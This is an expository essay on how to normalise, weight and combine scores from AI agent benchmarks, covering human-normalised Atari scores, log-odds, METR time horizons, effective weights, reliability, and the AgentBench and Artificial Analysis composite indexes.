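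Researchers who trained programs to play Atari video games ran into these problems long before there were language-model agents. A widely used collection has 57 games, each with its own scoring, so a raw average would mostly reflect the games that award points by the thousand. The field settled on a formula with two reference points, random play and an average human player:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

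Human normalization sets random play at 0 and the human's score at 1. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) likens this to minimum-to-maximum scaling, except that an agent can score above 1. The normalization makes scores intuitive, but it assumes that the gap between random and human play represents the same amount of skill in every game. Because it divides by that gap, a good agent's score becomes enormous in games where the human barely beats random play.

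*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) re-examined published results and found two algorithms, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, with normalised scores above 50 on the game James Bond. If an agent scored 50 on one of the paper's 55 games and played at random on the other 54, its mean score would be 0.91, which looks close to human level.

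Many researchers responded by reporting medians, and Agarwal and colleagues recommended the mean of the middle half of the scores. These remedies change only how the scores are combined. Another remedy changes the scale by capping each game's score at 1, so that superhuman play in one game can't make up for failure in another. Capping is sensible if human level is the goal, but it hides all progress beyond that.

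Agarwal and colleagues used a related measure, the average amount by which an agent's score falls short of 1, or human level, and the ranking of some algorithms changed. Recent algorithms had higher average scores than older ones, but seemed to do worse on the games where agents were still below human level. Large ratios on other games had hidden this weakness by raising the average.

Agarwal and colleagues found a similar problem with baselines on Procgen, a set of 16 games. Papers using Procgen usually divided scores by those of PPO, a standard training algorithm, and a few games with very high ratios had a large influence on the mean. They recommended scaling scores between each game's estimated minimum and maximum possible scores instead, because these limits don't change when a new algorithm is added to the comparison.

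*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) still uses human-normalised scores, but reports the mean of the middle half of them because agents easily master Breakout, Boxing and Krull, and their high scores on these games would inflate an ordinary mean. Language-model agents can also inflate the mean in environments where scores have no upper limit. In the simulated business of *E-Commerce Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with 11 times as much money as Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a designer used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the baseline and averaged this result with three environments where the two models tied, GPT-5.6 Sol would look 3.5 times as capable overall.

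### What a point is worth near the floor and the ceiling

Even within one environment, the same increase in score can reflect different gains in ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, assumes that a benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve as ability rises. A weak model fails nearly every task, so a modest gain in ability hardly changes its score. In the middle of the curve, many tasks are only slightly too easy or too hard for the model, so the same gain in ability raises the score much more. Near the top, the curve flattens again.

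Log-odds straighten the curve. If *p* is the share of tasks that a model solves, its odds are the number of successes per failure, and its log-odds are

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log-odds. A rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, about 18 times as much, because it halves the failures, and a rise from 1% to 2% also adds 0.70 because it doubles the successes. If the S-shaped curve is right, these figures are proportional to the gains in ability. But they can't be compared between environments whose curves differ in steepness, and log-odds don't apply to money or other scores that aren't proportions.

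Log-odds are also least precise near 0% and 100%. On a test of 100 tasks, moving from 98% to 99% means solving one more task. The standard error of the log-odds is about 0.71 at 98%, compared with 0.20 at 50%, so chance alone could easily produce that change. At exactly 0% or 100%, log-odds are infinite. The usual fix is to add half a success and half a failure, but this gives a model that solves no tasks a score of −4.6 on a 50-task test and −6.4 on a 300-task test.

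The lowest meaningful score isn't always zero. Random guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options scores about 25%, so a rise from 25% to 27% may be luck. A designer can correct for guessing by subtracting 25 from the percentage and dividing by 75. But no formula can recover differences between models if the test is too hard for all of them. Ho and colleagues point out that the first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, although GPT-2 is much more capable. An agent's first few points above zero can therefore be important, because they may be the first sign of a skill that had been developing undetected. They may also come from one lucky run, and only repeated runs can distinguish the two.

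### Finding the true maximum

Near the top of the scale, an agent's remaining failures may come from faulty tasks. If some tasks have wrong answers, missing information or no solution, even a perfect agent can't reach 100%. Dividing the score by the share of tasks that an agent could solve corrects for this.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) made two such corrections when it combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability. One was to CyberGym, which contains 1,507 known software flaws and requires an agent to crash each program using the flaw described. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw, so it set the maximum score at 95%.

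ExploitGym needed a much larger correction. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent receives a description of a flaw and must use it to run code of its choosing on the target. Not all of the flaws allow this. The benchmark's creators estimated that 60–70% do. Epoch AI set the maximum score at 65%, or about 584 tasks. Without that correction, an agent that exploited every usable flaw would appear to have failed more than a third of the tasks.

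The maximum matters most when models score close to it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.4% on BrowseComp and GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5%, a gain of 0.13 in log-odds. The gain between the same two models in the shell was 0.84. Suppose 7% of BrowseComp's tasks were faulty, so the true maximum was 93%. The models would then have solved 97.2% and 98.4% of the valid tasks, and the gain would be 0.56, or two-thirds of the gain in the shell. The size of the gain therefore depends on how many tasks the designer believes are faulty, even though the models' performance is the same.

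An error in the assumed maximum score matters less when agents score far below it. Epoch AI reports that any cap of 50% or more on ExploitGym would have given similar results. It was less confident about CyberGym, where it suspected that even 95% was too high. CyberGym's instructions don't make clear that only the described flaw counts, and the best models crash more than 95% of the programs if any flaw is allowed.

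When the maximum score is unknown, leaving a result out may be the best choice. Epoch AI omitted some of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview partly for this reason. For Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, it changed the unit instead. The benchmark measures how much simulated money an agent steals from 405 flawed smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency), but Epoch AI used the share of contracts exploited, which cannot exceed 100%.

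### Human time as a common unit

Because a success rate doesn't show how hard the tasks were, METR measures difficulty by how long each task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of their successful times, although some lengths are only expert estimates. Agents then make six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve for each agent:

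probability of success = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*β*(log<sub>2</sub>*h* − log<sub>2</sub>*t*)</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *β* is how steeply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. *h* is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

With a typical *β* of 0.6, an agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed on about 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. This agrees with the ratio reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method. The horizon measures how long tasks take a human, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster.

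In principle, time horizons put results from shell tasks and web tasks on the same scale. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested the idea on nine existing benchmarks. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on WebArena, which tests website use, and OSWorld, which tests desktop use. These shorter horizons were doubling at a similar rate but were roughly two years behind.

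The size of that gap is uncertain. METR had only overall scores for these two benchmarks, so it assumed a *β* of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce each score, a method that can give large errors. Poor tools may also have caused part of the gap. OSWorld's creators attributed 75% of failures there to inaccurate mouse clicks, although this may not explain the low scores on WebArena.

Even so, using human time as a common unit shows how far an agent's abilities differ between domains, which percentages would hide. But equal times don't mean equal difficulty for an AI, since a minute of human work on a website was evidently much harder for these models than a minute of programming. Averaging the horizons doesn't solve this problem. An agent with horizons of 100 minutes in software and 2 minutes on the web has a plain average of 51 minutes and a geometric mean of 14, and neither describes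 what it can do in either domain.

Human time isn't an even scale of difficulty within software either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to replace METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

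In some domains, task length doesn't work as a common unit because it only weakly predicts whether models succeed. METR excluded benchmarks where most models had a *β* below 0.25, meaning that a doubling in length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%. Long videos were little harder for models than short ones, perhaps because a question about an hour of video takes no more steps to answer than one about a short clip. The price of a freelance programming job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

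Estimates of how long tasks take people are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting the contractors' failed attempts would raise time horizons by 28–47%, and that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Horizons are therefore more reliable for tracking growth than for measuring what a model can do at a given time. METR (2026) again found a long-run doubling time of 196 days when it enlarged its set of tasks.

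The newest models are too capable for that set to measure precisely. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had too few very long tasks to estimate the horizon precisely, and many of the human completion times for those tasks were guesses. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

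The next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented new evaluations in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these include much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models were weaker where the work required judgment. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

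## Choosing the weights

Once the scores are on a common scale, a designer has to decide how much each environment counts. Childs, Elgie and colleagues (2004) point out in *IRT-Linked Standard Errors of Weighted Composites* that anyone who combines scores has to weight them. Even a plain sum weights its parts, through the number of tasks, the points available and the spread of the results. An environment's nominal weight is the multiplier the designer assigns to it. Its effective weight is the share of the variation in composite scores that it produces, which can differ greatly from the nominal weight.

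### Nominal and effective weights

If *X<sub>i</sub>* is a model's score in environment *i* and *w<sub>i</sub>* is that environment's nominal weight, the composite *C* is the sum of all the products *w<sub>i</sub>X<sub>i</sub>*. The effective weight of environment *i* is

*w<sub>i</sub>* Cov(*X<sub>i</sub>*, *C*) / Var(*C*)

Var(*C*), the variance, measures how widely the models' composite scores spread around their average. Cov(*X<sub>i</sub>*, *C*), the covariance, measures how strongly the scores in environment *i* rise and fall with the composite. An environment therefore has a large effective weight if its scores vary a lot and correlate strongly with the composite. The effective weights add up to 1.

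Four models in OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra have scores for both the shell (Terminal-Bench 4.0) and the web (BrowseComp). A plain average gives each test a nominal weight of 50%, but the effective weights are 89% for the shell and 11% for the web because the shell scores are much more spread out. The shell scores therefore almost entirely determine how the models rank on the average.

That isn't necessarily a mistake, because if the four models are about equally good at web research, a web test shouldn't do much to separate them. The nominal weights still determine how much each point adds to the score, and a point on BrowseComp adds as much as a point on Terminal-Bench. But a designer who describes such a score as "half shell, half web" should know that the two tests don't influence the ranking equally.

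An environment's effective weight also depends on which models are compared. It can be large across all models but almost zero among the top models. It can even be negative if models that do well in that environment tend to have low composite scores.

### Reliability of the composite

A composite also inherits chance error from its parts. If *σ<sub>i</sub>*² is the variance of the scores in environment *i* and *ρ<sub>i</sub>* is their reliability, then

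reliability of *C* = 1 − Σ *w<sub>i</sub>*²*σ<sub>i</sub>*²(1 − *ρ<sub>i</sub>*) / Var(*C*)

The term *σ<sub>i</sub>*²(1 − *ρ<sub>i</sub>*) is the part of an environment's variance that comes from chance. Multiplying a score by *w<sub>i</sub>* multiplies its variance by *w<sub>i</sub>*², so the sum Σ is the total chance variance in the composite. Dividing this sum by Var(*C*) gives the share of the composite's variance that comes from chance, and the rest comes from real differences between agents. The formula assumes that errors in different environments are independent.

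Correlations between environments make the composite more reliable, because they increase Var(*C*) without adding error. He (2009), in *Estimating the Reliability of Composite Scores*, gives the case of two equally weighted components with the same spread, the same reliability *r* and a correlation of *r*<sub>12</sub>. The composite's reliability is then (*r* + *r*<sub>12</sub>) / (1 + *r*<sub>12</sub>). For example, two tests that each have a reliability of 0.70 and have a correlation of 0.50 make a composite with a reliability of 0.80. If they don't correlate at all, the composite is no more reliable than either test.

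"Error" here means only chance. Unlike in McNeish and Wolf's model, skill at SQL counts as a real difference, because it would show up again if the agent repeated the test.

*Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2016) works through an invented but realistic exam with 100 multiple-choice questions and four written questions. The multiple-choice section had a reliability of 0.94 and the written section 0.79. With nominal weights of 60% and 40%, the sections accounted for 58% and 42% of the real differences between students, but the written section accounted for 68% of the chance error. The composite's reliability was 0.935, slightly lower than that of the multiple-choice section alone. A composite of 300 short database tasks and 20 long card games has the same imbalance.

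### Ways of setting weights

The most direct way to choose weights is by judgement. A company whose agents spend 70% of their time on databases can give databases 70% of the weight. Public exams often use this method. For example, Childs and colleagues studied an Ontario mathematics test whose policy required multiple-choice, short-answer and extended questions to count in the ratio 2:2:6. Such weights are easy to explain and argue about, but no data can prove them right or wrong. They are most convincing when they are based on something a reader can check, such as a record of what users ask agents to do.

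Designers can also weight environments by test length, often without meaning to. If Liu and colleagues had averaged the scores on all 1,014 AgentBench tasks together, the database would have had 30% of the weight and the card game 2%. Weighting by the expected number of rounds of interaction, which is closer to testing time, would have given the database 14% and the card game 6%. Neither measure has much to do with importance, since the size of a test mostly reflects what its tasks cost to write and run. Wainer and Thissen (1993), whom Childs and colleagues quote, found that weighting exam sections by testing time typically gives a less reliable total than the best available weights.

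*On the reliability of a weighted composite* (Mosier, 1943) showed that, to maximize reliability, a component's weight should rise with the sum of its correlations with the other components and fall with its error variance. The gain can be small. Brennan's figures imply that giving the multiple-choice section about 81% of the weight maximizes reliability, but only raises it from 0.935 to 0.949.

Reliability can also be the wrong goal. Suppose a buyer cares equally about databases and card games, and agents' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points in each, with a correlation of 0.3 between the two. As in the earlier AgentBench example, the standard error is 3 points for the database score and 11 for the card-game score. The table shows what happens as the card game's weight falls. Validity here is the correlation between the composite and the equally weighted average of the two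 true scores, which is what the buyer wants to know.

| Weight of card game | Reliability | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 29% | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 0% | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Moving some weight to the more reliable database test improves both figures. Once the other test's weight falls below 29%, reliability keeps rising but validity falls, because the composite increasingly measures only half of what the buyer wanted. Kane and Case (2004) found in *The Reliability and Validity of Weighted Composite Scores* that extra weight on the more reliable of two tests can improve validity, but that too much reduces it. A designer who removes a noisy environment to make a ranking more stable may be making this mistake, and playing more games would be a better solution.

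If the score is meant to predict an outcome, such as the share of an agent's code changes that engineers accept, the designer can estimate the weights from data. Regression finds the weights that make the composite score correlate most strongly with that outcome. But each model supplies only one data point. With eight environments and 20 models, regression will find weights that fit those 20 models well but may predict the outcome poorly for a new model.

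He also describes weighting by difficulty, which gives more credit for success on harder material. The drawback is that it also penalises failures on that material more heavily. AgentBench uses this kind of weighting.

### When equal weights are good enough

Researchers have long argued that the choice of weights hardly matters. In *Weighting Systems for Linear Functions of Correlated Variables When There Is No Dependent Variable*, Wilks (1938) showed that when a composite has many positively correlated components, different sets of positive weights give nearly the same ranking. Wainer (1976) extended the argument to prediction in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, finding that replacing the best regression weights with equal ones usually loses little accuracy. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) added that equal weights can predict new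 cases better than regression weights do, because they can't overfit a small sample.

These results hold only if the components are on comparable scales and scored in the same direction, so a designer has to reverse the scores on any test where lower is better. The results also depend on how many components there are and how closely the components correlate. Wang and Stanley (1970), in a review that Childs and colleagues quote, concluded that weights matter most when a composite has "but a few relatively independent variables".

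Agent composites often fit that description. The table compares an equally weighted composite with one that gives a quarter of its components four times the weight of the others, assuming all components have the same spread. The correlation of 0.73 is Epoch AI's median for pairs of benchmarks of all kinds, and 0.30 is roughly what Hardy and colleagues' nine agent benchmarks imply. The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

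| Components | Correlation between components | Correlation between the two composites | Pairs of models that change order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.73 | 0.997 | 2% |
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.985 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.977 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.912 | 13% |

With a shell, a website, a database and a game, these two sets of weights would therefore rank about one in seven pairs of models in opposite orders. Most of those pairs would have similar scores, but buyers usually have to choose between such models.

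Two sets of scores can correlate highly and still rate many individuals differently. In the Ontario test, Childs and colleagues tried three sets of weights, and the totals correlated at 0.97 or more with the unweighted total. But on one form of the test, they correlated at 0.92 when the official weights were compared with an item-response model, which sets its own weights. The two methods gave 27% of students different grades on a five-grade scale.

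### AgentBench's weights

To compute each model's overall score, including gpt-4's, Liu and colleagues divided its score in each environment by the average score of the first 27 models they tested there, then took the mean of the eight results. The last column shows the multipliers as nominal weights that add up to 100%.

| Environment | Average of 27 models | gpt-4's score | Score ÷ average | Nominal weight |
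|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 10.8 | 42.4 | 3.93 | 11% |
| Database | 13.0 | 32.0 | 2.46 | 10% |
| Knowledge graph | 13.9 | 58.8 | 4.23 | 9% |
| Card game | 12.0 | 74.5 | 6.21 | 10% |
| Puzzles | 3.5 | 16.6 | 4.74 | 35% |
| House | 13.0 | 78.0 | 6.00 | 10% |
| Shopping | 30.7 | 61.1 | 1.99 | 4% |
| Browsing | 11.6 | 29.0 | 2.50 | 11% |

The eight quotients add up to 32.06, so their average is 4.01. One puzzle point counts as much as 8.8 shopping points (30.7 / 3.5).

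That exchange rate explains why claude-instant has a higher overall score than text-davinci-002 but a lower plain average. Its 12.1-point lead on the puzzles adds 3.46 to its sum of quotients, while text-davinci-002 leads by 0.67 across the other seven environments combined. The two models would have tied if the average puzzle score had been 18 instead of 3.5, so their order depends on how badly other models did on 50 puzzles.

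The published scores of the ten commercial models correlate at 0.99 with their plain averages, as Wilks's work would predict for eight mostly correlated environments. Switching to plain averages changes only Claude-instant's position relative to the others.

Environments rescaled to have the same average score still have very different effective weights, because the spread of scores among the ten commercial models varies greatly from one environment to another.

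| Environment | Standard deviation of rescaled scores | Effective weight, published score | Effective weight, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 1.03 | 12% | 11% |
| Database | 0.93 | 10% | 11% |
| Knowledge graph | 0.83 | 8% | 12% |
| Card game | 1.92 | 25% | 28% |
| Puzzles | 1.42 | 17% | 5% |
| House | 1.82 | 22% | 26% |
| Shopping | 0.35 | −1% | −1% |
| Browsing | 0.92 | 8% | 8% |

The card game and the household tasks produce almost half of the differences in the published score, although they are only two of the eight environments and contain 70 of the 1,014 tasks. Shopping has 200 tasks, but its effective weight is slightly negative because claude-3 opus came second overall with by far the lowest shopping score of the ten models. Without that model, shopping's effective weight would be about 1%.

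Liu and colleagues chose their weights to keep the shopping environment from having too much influence on the score, and they largely succeeded. Across all 29 models, shopping's effective weight is 19% in a plain average and 7% in the published score. Shopping separated the weaker models from the better ones because many of the weaker models could barely do it. It didn't separate the commercial models from each other, whatever its weight, since nearly all of them shopped about equally well.

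The weights also reflect the models that were available in 2023. Nineteen of the 27 models behind the averages were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and 11 of the 27 scored exactly zero on the puzzles. A puzzle point would have been worth 5.8 shopping points if Liu and colleagues had averaged only the ten commercial models, and 14 if they had averaged only the open models.

Such weights go out of date as agents improve. An agent with perfect scores everywhere would get 10.1 overall, and more than a third of that would come from the puzzles. Their low average shows that they were hard for the models of the time, but is weak evidence of how hard they are for current ones. Recalculating the averages would fix this, but would also change every published score, which fixed weights were meant to prevent. Another solution is to publish a new version of the index with new weights and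 rescore the older models, if they are still available to test.

### Equal weights by task, benchmark or domain

A designer can give equal weight to every task, every benchmark or every domain. Liu and colleagues group their environments into three domains, which are code (shell, database and knowledge graph), games (cards, puzzles and household tasks) and web (shopping and browsing). When the original percentages are simply averaged, the order of the second- and third-ranked models depends on whether tasks, environments or domains are weighted equally.

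| Equal weight for each | claude-3 opus | glm-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 36.5 | 36.1 |
| Domain | 35.4 | 37.0 |
| Task | 36.8 | 41.4 |

GLM-4 scored more than twice as high as Claude-3 Opus in shopping, which contains a fifth of the tasks and makes up half of the web domain. Claude-3 Opus did better in the card game and the household tasks, which together count for a quarter of the total only if each environment has equal weight.

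Counting benchmarks equally gives a domain more weight just because it has more benchmarks. Suppose a composite has one benchmark each for shell, web, database and game tasks, and the designer adds two more shell benchmarks. Shell work's share of the total weight rises from 25% to 50%. Its effective weight rises further if, as is likely, the shell benchmarks correlate more strongly with each other than with the rest. If they correlate at 0.8, all other pairs correlate at 0.3, and all six benchmarks have the same spread of scores, shell work accounts for 58% of the variance in the composite. This can easily happen by accident, since researchers publish many more coding benchmarks than database ones.

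Averaging within each domain first keeps a domain from counting more just because it has more tests. The evaluator still has to decide what counts as a domain, and a small, noisy test can get a large weight if it is the only one in its domain.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its Intelligence Index, the most prominent composite in current use, on 27 October. The index combines judgement with equal weights for domains, giving each of its four categories 25% of the weight.

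| Category | Test | What it involves | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Office projects lasting several weeks | 91 | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business applications | 657 | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source software | 132 | 15% |
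| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks on the command line | 70 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 3,000 | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Expert questions in many fields | 1,000 | 10% |

AA-Omniscience's 15% weight consists of 10% for accuracy and 5% for not making up answers. If every task counted equally, this test would have 58% of the weight and the physics problems less than 1%.

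The small tests add more chance error to the index. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science, with a standard error of about 6 points if those tasks are a random sample of similar ones. This adds about 0.9 points of error to the index, while AA-Omniscience's accuracy score adds about a tenth as much. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this suggests, because all the models attempt the same tasks.

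The categories don't correspond to kinds of environment. In AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and both Terminal-Bench tests, agents work mainly by running commands and editing files on a machine. These tests span three categories and make up 55% of the index. No component is devoted to web browsing or games, so buyers interested in either will need other scores.

Artificial Analysis changed its weights several times in 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 4.0 gave 25% each to agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general tests in January. In June, version 4.1 raised agents to 34% and cut general tests to 18% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The largest component was then GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, at 20%. The weight of GDPval-AA fell to 10% in September, and version 5 removed the test and returned to four equally weighted categories.

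Version 4.2, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 4 September, dropped the science exam GPQA Diamond because it was saturated. A saturated test does almost nothing to separate the leading models, whatever its nominal weight. In the same announcement, the company also gave more weight to tests that are harder to game. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not, so the company doubled the weight, to 40%, of tests with private questions or answers. That weight is 60% in version 5.

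These revisions can change the results substantially even when the models stay the same. GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.3 points on version 4.1.1 and by 4 points on version 4.2. Between versions 4.3 and 5, the gap between the overall leader and the best open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer publishes for anyone to run) grew from 3 points to 12. That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, although its parameters had not yet been released. It had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%, but scored only 34% on the newly added Terminal-Bench-Science, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. The tests, the weights and some of the grading changed together, so the weights explain only part of these shifts. To track progress over time, the company now publishes a separate Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an item-response estimate.

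A component can also gain influence while its weight stays the same. The physics test CritPt has had a weight of 10% since September, but version 5 uses only 40 of its 70 revised questions. The company removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. On the remaining questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% at high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%, a gap of 11 points. If both models would solve all 30 removed questions, the gap on the full test would be about 6 points, so removing them nearly doubled the test's influence on the comparison.

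The scaling of AA-Briefcase has a similar effect. Artificial Analysis takes each model's Elo rating, which is based on comparisons between models' work, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore adds 5 percentage points on this component and 0.75 points on the index. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add 1.5 points to the index without any change to the table of weights.

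The leading models' scores are close enough for the choice of weights to matter. When version 5 came out, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra second with 57, although GPT-6 Astra scored higher on both science tests. On these rounded figures, giving science about 35% of the weight instead of 25% would have made the two models roughly level.

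## Choosing how far strong results may offset weak ones

In a weighted average, a good score in one environment makes up for a bad score in another at a fixed rate. In AgentBench's published score, 12 extra points in the card game offset a loss of 11.6 points in browsing, whether the browsing score falls from 29 to 17.4 or from 11.6 to zero. Claude-2 ranks fourth of 29 models despite scoring zero in browsing.

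A scoring rule is compensatory if it lets strong results offset weak ones. Using one means assuming that an agent's strengths make up for its failures. Other rules limit or prevent this offsetting.

| Rule | Calculation for eight environments | Effect of a single zero |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Sum of the scores, divided by 8 | Loses an eighth of the missing score |
| Geometric mean | Eighth root of the product of the scores | Composite is zero |
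| Median | Midpoint of the fourth- and fifth-highest scores | Little or none |
| Interquartile mean | Mean of the middle four scores | Little or none |
| Minimum | Lowest score | Composite is zero |
| Maximum | Highest score | None |
| Thresholds passed | Number of environments at or above a pass mark | At most one pass lost |
| Dominance | A ranks above B only if A is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere | Cannot rank above any model that scored more than zero there |

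Several of these rules belong to one family. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses the generalised mean of *K* scores,

*M<sub>p</sub>* = ((*x*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *x<sub>K</sub>*<sup>*p*</sup>) / *K*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

The power mean equals the arithmetic mean when *p* = 1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* falls towards minus infinity. Lower values of *p* therefore let strong results offset weak ones less. Raising *p* above 1 lets them offset more, and the power mean approaches the maximum as *p* rises towards infinity.

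### The rules applied to AgentBench

The table applies the rules to the six models with the highest published scores. Each score is first divided by the environment's average, as in the published method, because the minimum of the raw percentages would usually be the puzzle score. The last column counts the environments where a model scored at least twice the average.

| Model | Arithmetic (published) | Geometric | Median | Interquartile | Minimum | Maximum | Thresholds passed |
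|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4 | 4.01 | 3.71 | 4.08 | 3.85 | 1.99 | 6.21 | 7 |
| claude-3 opus | 3.11 | 2.77 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.91 | 5.38 | 7 |
| glm-4 | 2.89 | 2.83 | 2.77 | 2.85 | 2.01 | 4.06 | 8 |
| claude-2 | 2.49 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.37 | 0 | 4.63 | 6 |
| claude v1.3 | 2.44 | 2.22 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 0.90 | 4.46 | 5 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 2.32 | 2.22 | 2.45 | 2.40 | 1.23 | 3.02 | 5 |

GLM-4 ranks first by the minimum and fifth by the maximum. It beats GPT-4 on the minimum only because it scored half a point more in web shopping, the weakest environment for both models relative to the average. GPT-4's household score of 78, against GLM-4's 34, does not affect that comparison. *VAHBench* (2026), a test of agents that make long videos, rejects the minimum because this method discards every improvement outside the worst dimension.

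Counting the environments each model passes also puts glm-4 first, but the result depends on the pass mark. At three times the average, gpt-4 passes in five environments and glm-4 in three. Counting also treats a narrow miss like a complete failure, so gpt-4's 1.99 in shopping adds no more to its total than claude-2's zero in browsing.

The median and the interquartile mean have the opposite weakness, because they ignore a few very bad scores as well as a few very good ones. Claude-2's browsing score could have been anything from 0 to 23 without changing its interquartile mean.

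Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean mainly because it is more precise than the median. They raised a copy of one algorithm's results by a known percentage and counted how many training runs it took to detect the difference. With the median, detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs and a 10% improvement took 100, while the interquartile mean needed far fewer. The interquartile mean also falls sharply when an algorithm scores zero on nearly half the games, while the median may not change. These are good reasons to use it for comparing training methods across dozens of games. Dropping the two weakest results is much harder to justify when there are only eight environments, each chosen because it matters.

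Dominance needs no weights or common scale, since it only compares scores within each environment. But it ranks only seven of the 45 pairs among AgentBench's ten commercial models. Gpt-4 fails to dominate claude-2 because it scored 61.1 in shopping and claude-2 scored 61.4, a difference that could easily be chance. Ignoring deficits of up to one point would raise the number of ranked pairs to ten.

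Agarwal and colleagues describe a looser version, in which one algorithm dominates another if, for every possible score, at least as many of its runs exceed that score. One algorithm's strong result on one game can then match the other's strong result on a different game. Even this looser version rarely ranks two algorithms when there are many tasks.

### What the geometric mean rewards

A geometric mean lets strong results offset weak ones, but it compares percentage changes instead of points. Doubling one score cancels the halving of another, so an extra point raises the mean most where the agent is weakest. For gpt-4, one more point on the puzzles, where it scored 16.6, raises the mean about as much as 4.7 more points in the household environment, where it scored 78.

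*VAHBench* illustrates the effect with two sets of three scores, (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0.75, 0.05). Both have an arithmetic mean of 0.6, but the geometric mean is 0.600 for the first and 0.335 for the second.

When the scores are success rates, the choice of mean depends on whether each job needs one environment or both. Suppose one agent succeeds at 60% of shell tasks and 60% of web tasks, and another succeeds at 90% and 30%. If shell and web tasks arrive separately in equal numbers, both agents complete 60% of them, and the arithmetic mean is the right summary. If every job has a shell part and a web part, and success on one is independent of success on the other, the first agent completes 36% of jobs and the second 27%. The geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two success rates, so it ranks agents by how often they would finish jobs that need both environments.

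On that reading, claude-2's composite of zero is correct, since an agent that can't browse will never finish a job that involves browsing. For other purposes the zero is absurd, because it puts claude-2 below codellama-34b, an open model from Meta that did worse in all seven other environments.

Designers usually avoid zeros by setting a floor, a small positive number that replaces any lower score. But the data don't determine what the floor should be, and claude-2's rank depends on the value chosen.

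| Floor, in percentage points | claude-2's geometric mean | Rank among ten commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.74 | 6th |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 8th |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 9th |
| 0.000001 | 0.31 | 10th |

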